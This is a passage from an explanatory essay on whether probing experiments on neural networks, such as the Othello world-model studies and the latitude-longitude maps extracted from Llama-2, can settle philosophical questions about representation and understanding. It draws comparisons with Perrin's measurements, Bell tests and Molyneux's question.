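# Can experiments on AI systems settle philosophical questions about representation and world models?

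## What the dispute is about

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. Researchers can read the numbers a trained network computes between input and output, and change them while it runs. Some of what they find looks like a representation of the world, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what follows.

Much of the argument goes back to one small experiment. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. The network learned to continue games with legal moves, and the researchers could read the positions of the discs from its internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to change one disc, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

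People draw different conclusions from this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the network as a compelling example of an internal model of something external, and treats such models as a sign of understanding. Others would accept that the network represents the board but deny that this shows understanding. According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however large it grows. Anyone who agrees with them will probably say the same of a network trained only on the names of squares. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa raises the more empirical worry that models of this kind often fail under closer inspection.

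Much of the dispute is about which conclusions the original measurements support, not whether the measurements are correct. Following it requires a few concepts from both philosophy and AI research.

### Reading and changing a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them over many examples to reduce a measure of error, so nobody sets them by hand. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for a given input.

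A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens so far. It generates text by repeatedly selecting a token and adding it to the input. Li and colleagues used the same design but treated each game as a sentence, with a vocabulary of sixty "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model only predicts the next word and therefore cannot be doing anything more interesting. The argument fails because a system trained to predict the next word may have learned to do other things in order to predict well. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that it has, so researchers have to examine the system to find out.

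The usual instrument for looking is a probe, a simple function that a researcher trains to read a chosen fact off an activation. Suppose a layer has only four numbers (each layer of the Othello network had 512), and that for some game they are

(1, −1, 3, 0.5).

The researcher wants to know whether the square C3 has a disc on it. She collects activations from many games in which she knows the answer and searches for four weights that separate the occupied cases from the empty ones. Say she arrives at the weights (1, −1, 0, 2), with the rule that a total above zero means "occupied". Then

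1×1 + (−1)×(−1) + 0×3 + 2×0.5 = 3,

and the probe reports a disc. In another game the activation is (1, 2, 3, 0), the total comes to 1 − 2 + 0 + 0 = −1, and the probe reports an empty square. No single number stands for the disc. The fact lies in a weighted combination of three of them, and the probe ignores the remaining one.

If the probe is also right about games it wasn't trained on, the activation carries the information. But this is only a correlation, and the information may be a by-product that nothing later in the network depends on.

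To find out whether the network uses the information, the researcher intervenes by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as her hypothesis predicts. In the first game she might raise the second number from −1 to 3. The total drops to 1 − 3 + 0 + 1 = −1, the probe now reads "empty", and the later layers compute from the altered numbers. If the network then predicts moves that would be legal with C3 empty, its output depended on what the probe had found. The same pair of tests works on ordinary language. Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about whether a subject is singular or plural makes language models worse at matching verbs to subjects.

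### Three questions in one finding

Are such states representations, and if so, what do they represent? In machine learning, "representation" often just means an activation. Philosophers mean a state that has content, meaning it is about something and can be wrong about it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates the vehicle, the part of the network that represents something, from the content, the thing outside the network that it represents. In the four-number example, the vehicle is the weighted combination and the content is supposedly a disc on C3. The essay points out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake finding a vehicle for finding its content.

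The content of the toy state is less certain than it seems. In Othello, discs change colour but never leave the board, and only the four centre squares start out filled. So C3 holds a disc exactly when the token "C3" has already occurred in the list of moves. The state could therefore be about a disc or about a token in the list, and the probe and the intervention would give the same results either way. Because whether a square is occupied follows so simply from the input, Li and colleagues also probed for the colour of each disc. The list of moves determines colour too, but working it out takes a much longer calculation. Choosing between the two interpretations requires a theory of content, which is a philosophical account of what makes a state about one thing and not another. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the internal states of language models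 meet key conditions of several such theories.

Whether the system understands anything is a separate question. A fuel gauge carries information about the tank, the driver relies on it, and it can be wrong, yet nobody thinks the gauge understands fuel. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts accounts of what more understanding requires into two families. On model-based accounts, understanding depends on what the system has inside it, and on ability-based accounts, it depends on what the system can do. Either kind may also require something else, such as the right causal history or conscious experience. The Othello result bears directly on the model-based accounts but provides no evidence about conscious experience.

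The remaining question is whether the structure that networks learn also exists in the world. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned highly similar board features. One natural explanation for such agreement is that the structure exists independently of the models. This is uncontroversial for Othello, because people invented the board. The claim is contentious when applied to nature, where nobody has an authoritative set of rules to check it against.

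A person can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to the others, for example by holding that the network represents the board but understands nothing and has no bearing on what reality is like.

### Realism and underdetermination

Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are approximately true of a world independent of us, including its unobservable parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* distinguishes the view's metaphysical, semantic and epistemological sides. For electrons, these are the claims that electrons exist whatever anyone thinks, that statements about them are true or false in the ordinary way, and that physics gives good reason to believe some of those statements.

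Instrumentalists treat talk of electrons as a tool for predicting what we can observe. Constructive empiricists allow that such talk may be literally true, but hold that accepting a theory requires believing only that it fits the observable facts. Pragmatists, as the term is used here, judge a representation by what it lets a system do rather than by its likeness to a mind-independent reality. Structural realists are closer to realists, since they hold that science gets the structure of the world right but does not reveal the nature of the things in it. AI research most readily suggests this version of realism, because separately trained networks share at most a pattern of relations.

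Realists face the persistent problem of underdetermination, in which incompatible accounts fit all the evidence equally well. The disc and the word on C3 are a small example. Tulodziecki describes underdetermination as one of the main arguments for the view that we are never justified in believing claims about unobservables. Realists answer that many famous rivals, such as the wave and particle theories of light, fit the evidence equally well only until new evidence distinguished them. That reply has some force for networks, where a researcher can run a new experiment in an afternoon, but it doesn't help when the rivals predict the same result for every possible experiment.

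*The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this contrastive underdetermination and distinguishes it from a holist kind, in which a failed prediction shows that at least one of several assumptions is wrong but not which one. Research on neural networks has produced an example of the holist kind. Li and colleagues found that linear probes, the sort used above, were poor at reading the colours of the discs on the board, and they inferred that the network did not store the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced the failure to a different assumption, that the network represents discs as black or white. Linear probes do well when they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead.

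### How divided opinion has been

The question about understanding has drawn the most public argument of the three. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell contrasts the views of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Sutskever holds that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed and usable model of the world. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence".

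Their colleagues were also divided. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) polled people who work on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They ran the poll in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Of the 327 active researchers in the sample, 51% of those who took a side agreed. For models that also receive images or other data, 67% agreed.

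The even split is partly due to who answered. In the United States 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word, so two respondents with identical beliefs about what models can do might well have given opposite answers.

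That poll is now dated, and newer ones have asked different people different questions. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers from several fields which ingredients of intelligence current systems lack. Only 36% marked language understanding as lacking, which Højer and colleagues read as a change since 2022. The comparison is weak because the earlier question was about what some model could do in principle, and because leaving an ingredient unmarked doesn't show that a respondent thinks current systems have it. For example, 47% did not mark embodiment as lacking, although ChatGPT has no body. In the same survey, only 29% agreed that current systems are intelligent.

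Answers also differ by profession. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues asked about a hundred people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models know things now. Among the philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. The two groups also favoured different definitions of knowledge. About half of the computer scientists agreed that knowledge is simply true belief, while about half of the philosophers rejected that definition.

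All these answers predate the models of 2026, but better models have not brought agreement. In October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the field as "deeply divided" over understanding. In September 2026 *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* sorted the parties into "anthropomorphisers", who freely apply words like "understanding" to models, and "deflationists", who want to describe them only in terms of statistics and matrix multiplication.

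### Fact, bridge principle, conclusion

More evidence does not bring the parties to agreement. Millière and Buckner suggest this is because researchers start from different assumptions about meaning and representation, often without stating them, and these assumptions determine which evidence counts.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the dispute with two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test right. EQUATION uses Newton's laws to compute the distance as half the gravitational acceleration times the square of the time. It gets 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree on both scores and on how both systems work. But Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, while Dr Decode concludes that EQUATION does, because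 its formula captures something about how the data arise.

What divides them is a bridge principle, a premise that links a measured fact to a philosophical conclusion. For Dr Benchmark, good performance is at least part of what understanding consists in. For Dr Decode, performance is only indirect evidence, and understanding lies in the internal structure. Neither premise is a result of the test. The arguments that start from experiments on networks have the same three parts:

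| Measured fact | Bridge principle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the board off the activations, and changing them changes the predicted moves to match | A state that carries information and guides the output is a representation | The network represents the board |
| The same | Whatever uses an internal model of a subject understands that subject | The network understands Othello |
| Separately trained models organise the same inputs in similar ways | Learners agree because they have found a structure that exists independently of them | The world has that structure |

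A new experiment can overturn an entry in the left-hand column. Assessing the middle column mostly requires counterexamples, rival definitions and attention to wording. For example, under the principle in the top row, the state in C3 counts as a representation because it carries information and guides the output. It does both whether it concerns a disc or a word in a list, so the principle doesn't yet determine what the state represents.

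## What it takes for an experiment to settle a philosophical question

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could run tests for years without agreeing on what understanding is. Experiments have made more progress on other philosophical disputes. Measurements on grains of resin ended a long argument over whether atoms exist. Experiments on pairs of particles ruled out a picture of nature that Einstein had defended, and eye surgery in India let researchers test a question about perception that had been open since 1688. Each result left part of the dispute unresolved, and those parts are a guide to what experiments on neural networks will probably leave open.

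### Perrin counts molecules

In 1900 a respectable scientist could still doubt that atoms existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, Wilhelm Ostwald, Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach all rejected them, and thermodynamics could deal with much of heat and chemistry without assuming any hidden structure in matter. Chemistry gave the atomists only ratios between weights, so they knew that an oxygen molecule had to weigh sixteen times as much as a hydrogen molecule, but not what either weighed. Perrin (1926) pointed out in *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* that the formulae of chemistry would stay exactly the same if every atom became a billion times smaller.

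The atomists lacked a reliable value for Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance (32 grams of oxygen, for instance). Dividing the weight of that quantity by N gives the absolute weight of a single molecule. Physicists working on the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of colliding molecules, had estimated N at between 40 × 10²² and 120 × 10²². But they had to assume, among other things, that molecules are spheres, so a sceptic could dismiss the result.

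The French physicist Jean Perrin found a way to weigh molecules with a microscope. Air thins with altitude, and a gas of heavier molecules thins faster. In oxygen at 0 °C, the density halves with every 5 kilometres. Perrin reasoned that tiny grains of resin in water, which jitter constantly (Brownian movement), might thin with height as a gas does, and he found that they did. In one of his emulsions, the density of grains halved with every 6 microns. That distance is about 830 million times smaller than the one for oxygen, so a grain must weigh about 830 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. A grain is large enough to measure, so Perrin could calculate the weight of the molecule.

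A grain about three-quarters of a micron across and a fifth denser than water has a mass of about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, after subtracting the mass of the water it displaces. Dividing by 830 million gives about 5.3 × 10⁻²³ grams for one oxygen molecule, so 32 grams of oxygen contain about 60 × 10²² molecules. Perrin's most careful measurement with this method gave 68 × 10²², compared with the modern value of 60.2 × 10²².

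One such measurement would have convinced few people, because so much depended on the assumption that grains act like molecules. But Einstein had worked out how far a grain should drift in a given time, and how much it should rotate, if molecules were hitting it, and both formulas contained N. So did theories of the blue sky, of the light from hot bodies and of radioactivity. Perrin's lecture lists these values among others:

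| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Thinning of resin grains with height | 68 |
| Drift of single grains | 64 |
| Rotation of single grains | 65 |
| Blueness of the sky | 65 |
| Radiation from a black body | 64 |
| Electric charge on microscopic dust | 61 |
| Radioactivity | 62–70 |

If there were no molecules, it would be very odd for these numbers to agree. Coko reports in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that Perrin thought his height experiment could have given any value from zero to infinity. Most of the researchers also worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, so they could not have steered their results towards a common figure.

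### Testing the assumptions as well

Duhem, one of the sceptics, argued that a hypothesis in physics yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, because the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge. A successful prediction is also ambiguous, because two false assumptions can cancel each other out.

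Perrin ran into this problem in 1908, when Victor Henri filmed Brownian grains and found that they did not move as Einstein's formula predicted. Perhaps molecules were not the only cause of the movement, or Einstein or Henri had made a mistake. According to Coko, Perrin at first suspected the formula. He then repeated the test with grains whose size he already knew. From about 3,000 displacements he calculated N = 70.5 × 10²², the same value his height experiments had given at that stage.

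Perrin and his collaborators checked other assumptions one at a time. Critics doubted whether Stokes's law, which gives the speed at which a sphere sinks through a liquid, held for such small grains, and according to the Einstein Papers, Perrin tested it. Later René Costantin, who worked under him, noticed that grains move more slowly near a wall. Perrin had got one of his values, 69, from grains 6 microns above the bottom of the preparation. Measurements farther from the walls lowered it to 64.

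Coko argues that the agreement between methods supported the auxiliary assumptions as well as the value of N. If one of those assumptions had been badly wrong, the methods that relied on it should have given different answers from the methods that didn't. (Robert Hudson instead thinks Perrin trusted the height experiment and used it to calibrate the rest.) Comparing methods would not expose an error in an assumption they all shared, however many methods there were. Separately trained neural networks often learn from much the same data, which is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from their agreement.

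### Van Fraassen's reply

Perrin's work ended the remaining opposition among scientists. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* called the impact of molecules "the only irrefutable explanation" of Brownian movement. Philosophers have been harder to satisfy, and the best-known dissenter is Bas van Fraassen. His *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008) argues that Perrin did something important, but that philosophers are wrong to describe it as a proof that atoms are real.

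He starts with an older dispute, in which followers of Descartes complained that Newton had filled physics with occult qualities, because nobody directly measures a mass or a force. Newtonians answered by showing how to measure them. When two weights hang over a pulley, their acceleration is proportional to (M − m)/(M + m), so measuring it gives the ratio of the masses. But that formula comes from Newton's laws, so a Cartesian who rejects those laws has no reason to call the procedure a measurement of mass.

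Van Fraassen thinks the same is true of theories in general. He holds that in science, every significant quantity in a theory must have a value that someone could determine by measurement, with the theory's help, and that different ways of determining it must agree. He calls this empirical grounding. To keep the requirement from being trivial, he borrows the philosopher Clark Glymour's condition that the same measurements could have had results that the theory could not accommodate. For example, the constant R in the gas law PV = RT can be calculated from readings of pressure, volume and temperature. If these are 2, 3 and 30 in one reading and 3, 1 and 15 in another, both readings give R = 0.2. If the second temperature had been 11, the second reading would have given about 0.27, and no single value of R would have fitted both.

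For a century the atomic theory had contained quantities that nobody could determine in this way. Van Fraassen thinks Perrin's real achievement was to finish making them measurable. He points out that Perrin modelled molecules as hard elastic balls, which other physicists had already shown to be inadequate, so his success can hardly have shown that the theory was true. He adds that Perrin assumed from the start that matter is made of particles. Perrin himself also noted that N can be eliminated by setting two formulas for it equal to each other. This leaves a law that connects, for example, radioactive decay with the jittering of grains, without referring to anything invisible.

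The view behind this is van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that science aims only at empirical adequacy, or being right about everything observable. Chemistry World's *Questioning the purpose of science* presents him as holding that Perrin showed only that the atomic hypothesis is empirically adequate. But on van Fraassen's own view, Perrin could not have shown even that, because empirical adequacy covers every observable event in the history of the universe. He thinks no evidence could establish it, any more than it could establish truth. He takes his disagreement with realists to be about what science is for.

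Better instruments won't resolve that disagreement, because van Fraassen counts as observable only what a person could perceive without them. He can therefore accept modern images of single atoms as good data and still withhold belief in atoms.

His historical points damage realism less than they seem to. A measurement can establish that something is there, and how much of it, even if the theory behind the measurement is wrong about what the thing is like. Chen and Hricko take roughly this view in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*. They argue that Perrin justified belief in atoms in a minimal sense, as discrete, unobservable, countable particles, but did not confirm the kinetic theory, because he used it to do the counting. This seems about right as an assessment of the evidence, although a constructive empiricist can still withhold even the minimal belief without misreading the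 data.

### Bell's limit of 2

Van Fraassen remarks that scientists ignore hidden-variable theories until someone suggests a way to test them. Something like this happened in quantum mechanics, which gives only probabilities for the results of many measurements. Einstein thought the theory must be leaving something out. He favoured a picture in which particles carry definite properties (the hidden variables) that fix the results in advance, and in which nothing done to one particle can instantly affect another far away. For decades, whether to accept this picture looked like a matter of taste. Nobody knew of an experiment where it would make a difference to the results until the physicist John Bell found one in 1964.

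Two distant stations each receive one particle from a pair. At each station an experimenter picks one of two settings at random and gets a result, which is either +1 or −1. Call the results for the two settings A and A′ at one station, and B and B′ at the other. Now suppose that each pair carries definite values for all four, and that the values at one station don't depend on the setting at the other. Then for any single pair

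AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is +2 or −2. So the total is always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs, S, cannot exceed 2. No experimenter can measure all four values on one pair, but she can estimate each of the four averages from different pairs, as long as her choice of settings is independent of what the particles carry. Quantum mechanics predicts that for suitable pairs S can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

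Physicists reported values above the limit from the 1970s onwards. But as *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) explains, every experiment up to 2015 needed additional assumptions. In some, the detectors missed many particles, and physicists had to assume that the ones they detected were typical. In others, a signal could have passed between the stations in time to influence the result, and they had to assume that none did. These are auxiliary assumptions of the kind Duhem had in mind, and a determined defender of Einstein could blame them for the results.

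Bas Hensen and colleagues closed both loopholes at once in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015). They used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and completed each measurement in less than the roughly 4.3 microseconds light takes to cover that distance. They also recorded a result for every pair they had prepared. In 245 trials they found S = 2.42 ± 0.20, and they calculated that a theory of Einstein's kind would produce a value at least this high by chance with a probability of at most 3.9%.

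That is not overwhelming, but a second run on the same equipment gave 2.35, and within three months two other groups found violations with photons, where the likely sources of error are quite different. One of those groups put the corresponding probability below 10⁻³⁰.

The experiments refute a package of assumptions, and they don't show which member to throw out. According to *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018), the tests closed the significant loopholes that experimenters could avoid. One they couldn't avoid is the assumption that the settings are independent of the particles, since some common cause in the distant past might have arranged both. The main interpretations of quantum mechanics survive by giving up different things:

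| Interpretation | Assumption it gives up |
|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | Nothing done to one particle instantly affects a distant one |
| Copenhagen-style views | Quantities have definite values before anyone measures them |
| Many-worlds | Each measurement has a single result |
| Superdeterminism | The choice of settings is independent of the particles |

All of these are compatible with a value of 2.42, so Bell tests cannot choose between them. Whether more than one may legitimately stand is a further question. People even disagree about how to describe the combination of assumptions that the tests refuted. Bell thought that locality, the ban on instant influence, was the false assumption, because it implies definite values once one accepts the perfect correlations that quantum mechanics predicts. Others keep locality and reject definite values. But nobody can reasonably keep both, as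 Einstein did, without accepting superdeterminism or many results per measurement.

### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish writer William Molyneux sent John Locke a puzzle. A man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight, could he tell by looking which was which? Molyneux and Locke both thought not, because the man would have to learn from experience which look goes with which feel. Leibniz thought the man could work it out if someone told him that the two shapes were in front of him, because a cube has corners and a sphere has none, whether seen or touched. The puzzle bears on whether sight and touch give people one idea of shape, or two ideas that they learn to connect.

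Richard Held and colleagues tested it in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011). Their subjects were five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth because of cataracts or clouded corneas and had had surgery within the previous two days. They used twenty pairs of shapes like toy building blocks, large enough for someone with poor eyesight to see. A patient examined one shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. The patients were right 98% of the time using only touch and 92% using only sight. When they felt the first shape and then looked at the pair, they were right 58% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Three of them retook the test later and did much better, one after only five days.

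Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no. The 92% matters because it seems to rule out another explanation, that the patients couldn't see the shapes well enough. In 2012 the philosopher John Schwenkler argued that it doesn't, because a patient can match two identical views by comparing outlines or patches of light, without seeing either as a solid object. If she doesn't yet see solid shapes, she has nothing to compare with what she felt. He suggested letting patients move around the objects or watch them move. The philosopher Kevin Connolly suggested using flat raised figures, so that patients wouldn't need to see depth.

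The patients' quick improvement doesn't help settle the question, because they may have been learning which look goes with which feel, or just learning to see depth. Even a cleaner experiment would have different implications for Leibniz and Locke, because Leibniz allowed the blind man to reason about what he saw, while Locke asked what the man could say with certainty at first sight.

### Where experiment stops

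Bell's question was easier to test than Molyneux's mainly because Bell had said what would count as failure. His package of assumptions implied a numerical prediction, which turned out to be wrong. Perrin's rivals could at least see that a wide scatter in N would have been evidence against atoms. Molyneux's phrase "recognise by sight" has no clear criterion for failure until someone specifies how well the patient must see, how long she may look and whether she may reason. Similarly, someone has to say which observations would make "the network represents the board" false before a result can count for or against it.

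The studies also differ in how they treated their auxiliary assumptions. Perrin could check Stokes's law, and physicists could build better detectors, without first agreeing about atoms or hidden variables. Held's study depended on the patients seeing solid shapes but did not test this separately. Experiments with probes also depend on auxiliary assumptions. Linear probes failed on the Othello network because of the labels "black" and "white", and later researchers could replace those labels and run the test again.

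None of this work settled whether accepting a theory means believing in its unobservable parts, or which assumption a physicist should drop after a Bell test. Philosophers disagree about what sort of questions these are. Rudolf Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) separates questions asked within a linguistic framework from questions about the framework itself. "How many molecules are in 32 grams of oxygen?" has an answer within the framework of chemistry, and Perrin found it. "Do molecules really exist?" is different if it is a question about whether to talk in terms of molecules at all. Carnap thought that was a practical decision. Evidence bears on whether a framework is fruitful or clumsy, but in his view choosing one is not a factual matter.

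Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that no sharp line separates statements that are true by virtue of meaning from those that are true by virtue of fact, and that we test statements against experience "only as a corporate body". On his view, a scientist whose results conflict with her theory can revise a measurement, a law or, in an extreme case, a principle of logic. She makes all these choices on the same grounds, such as simplicity and fit with her other beliefs. Philosophy is then continuous with science. If the best overall theory includes molecules, Quine sees no further question about whether they really exist.

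This difference affects how each would treat a bridge principle, such as the premise that a state which carries information and guides the output is a representation. Carnap would treat the premise as a proposal for using the word, which researchers may adopt if it helps them, and someone who preferred a stricter use would not be wrong about any network. Quine would judge the premise together with the rest of the theory. If a stricter notion of representation predicted when networks fail and the looser one did not, he would count that as evidence that the stricter notion gets something right about networks.

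Quine's view is more hopeful for experimenters, and it fits the history of words like "atom", whose meaning changed as physicists learned more. But it is little help until a theory of that kind exists. Until then, Carnap's diagnosis often applies. Some of the even split in the 2022 poll may have come from respondents using "understand" in different ways, and no result about a language model would have removed that part of the disagreement.

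## Testing whether a network has learned a world model

Anyone who claims that a network has a world model should be able to say what result would show that it doesn't. Researchers test this claim in two ways. Some look inside the network for a structure that matches the state of the world. Others teach the network something new and check whether it generalises as a system with that model would. Networks trained on Othello do well on the first test and badly on the second.

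### A definition based on activations

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, proposed a definition that covers most work with probes. All three had worked on the original Othello experiment. Their definition has the following parts:

| Part | In general | In the Othello experiment |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | A game in progress |
| α | The way someone records the world as data | Writing down the moves |
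| X | The network's input | The list of moves |
| f₁ | The first part of the network | The early layers |
| Z | The activations | The 512 numbers at a middle layer |
| g | A simple function of the activations | A probe |
| φ | A simple summary of the world | Noting what is on each square |
| M | The world model | The contents of all 64 squares |

There are two ways to get from a game to the contents of the squares. Someone can look at the board and note what is on each one. Or she can write down the moves, feed them to the network, stop at a middle layer and apply the probe. The activations contain a world model if both routes give the same answer for every state w of the world:

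g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Real networks make mistakes, so the two sides only need to agree approximately. The definition also covers only the current state, so a network can satisfy it without being able to predict what would happen after a different move. But researchers who build planning systems usually expect a world model to do that too.

Both g and φ have to be simple. If g could be any function, a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself, and its success would not show that the network had done so. Researchers usually require g to be linear, like the weighted sum for square C3. It is harder to say what makes φ simple when the world is a living room or a writer's mood. In such cases Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept any summary that a person can understand, a standard they admit is vague.

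A model can meet these requirements and still be uninteresting, so they add conditions. The model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function computes it directly from the input. A model of whether square C3 is occupied fails this condition, because the list of moves gives the answer directly, but a model of the colour of the disc on C3 passes.

The world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can compute it from the network's output. For example, if researchers train a network to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, they will find that information in its activations, but only because they trained it to output those labels.

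Finally, a model is *causal* if the later layers use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers held that unit at one value, the network produced favourable text, and at another value it produced unfavourable text. The unit doesn't determine which character comes next, so this model explains only one aspect of the output.

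The definition excludes some systems that never make a mistake. Suppose a program finds the legal moves in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in an enormous table. Its answers are always correct, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Between input and output, the program holds only a row number, and a weighted sum cannot convert that number into the state of the board.

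The verdict is less clear if the program has a separate unit for each row and switches on the one it needs. A weighted sum could then produce the right board every time, because the weights for each row can store that row's board. But that probe would be useless for any row it hadn't been fitted to. A sensible limit on g must therefore restrict the number of weights as well as the form of the function, and the probe must work on cases outside its training data.

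### Maps of the world in a language model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a world model in a literal sense by trying to extract a map from Llama-2, a family of language models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those activations.

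The probes' scores are R² values, which measure how much of the variation in a quantity a prediction accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 on places left out of their training data. The same method gave 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark called these results "basic ingredients of a world model" and said they did not amount to a dynamic causal model. They also pointed out how a probe could produce a map that the language model doesn't have. Suppose the model stores only which country each place is in, with a separate feature for each country. A latitude probe could give the feature for France a weight of 47 and the feature for Kenya a weight of 0, and so place every city at the latitude of its country's centre. The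 probe would have learned those latitudes from its own training data.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model had learned more than a list of countries by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Chance would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out of training. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had learned more than a list of countries.

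A more general worry is that the geography may come from word statistics. Texts about neighbouring places use many of the same words, so a count of which words occur together already contains a rough map. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) suggested in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* that models could pick up geography from such statistics. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg name Gurnee and Tegmark's map as a case where nobody has yet shown that the world model is learned in their sense.

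Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well word statistics alone predict place coordinates in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one for each word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. He averaged the vectors for names of several words, so no network processed the names. Linear probes on these vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places with the same name, reached 0.79. Barenholtz also examined which words carry the information and found that places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while places farther west have vectors closer to those of the names of American universities.

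Llama-2 still does better. Half of its predictions fall within 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. But always guessing the average position for a place's country would give an R² of at least 0.96, so a high R² on this task is less impressive than it looks. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and actual latitudes is 0.35, against 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, everything he tested did worse than guessing the average.

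A language model doesn't receive counts of neighbouring words as its input, so it must have learned these associations during training. Barenholtz's comparison weakens the inference from a readable map to the conclusion that the model has something beyond word associations. Llama-2's better ordering within countries could come from something more like a map or from richer associations, and he does not claim to distinguish them. His comparison also doesn't cover experiments that change the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark ran some of these experiments on individual units that respond to place or time, and they regard the results as strong evidence that the model uses what those units encode.

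### What the Othello experiments measured

Othello is a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly what the input contains and can compute the correct board for any game. Li and colleagues trained one network on about 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. The move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't simply memorised games, they trained another network on data that excluded every game opening with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves. The second network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

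The best probe on the trained network was itself a small two-layer network, and it misclassified 1.7% of the squares. Such a probe might have been computing the board state by itself, so Li and colleagues also tried it on a network with random weights, where its error rate never fell below 25%. The low error rate on the trained network therefore depended on something that network had gained in training.

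They then tested whether the network uses the information. In 1,000 positions, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's training data can't have included a game that leads to such a board, so memorized games are a poor explanation of its predictions.

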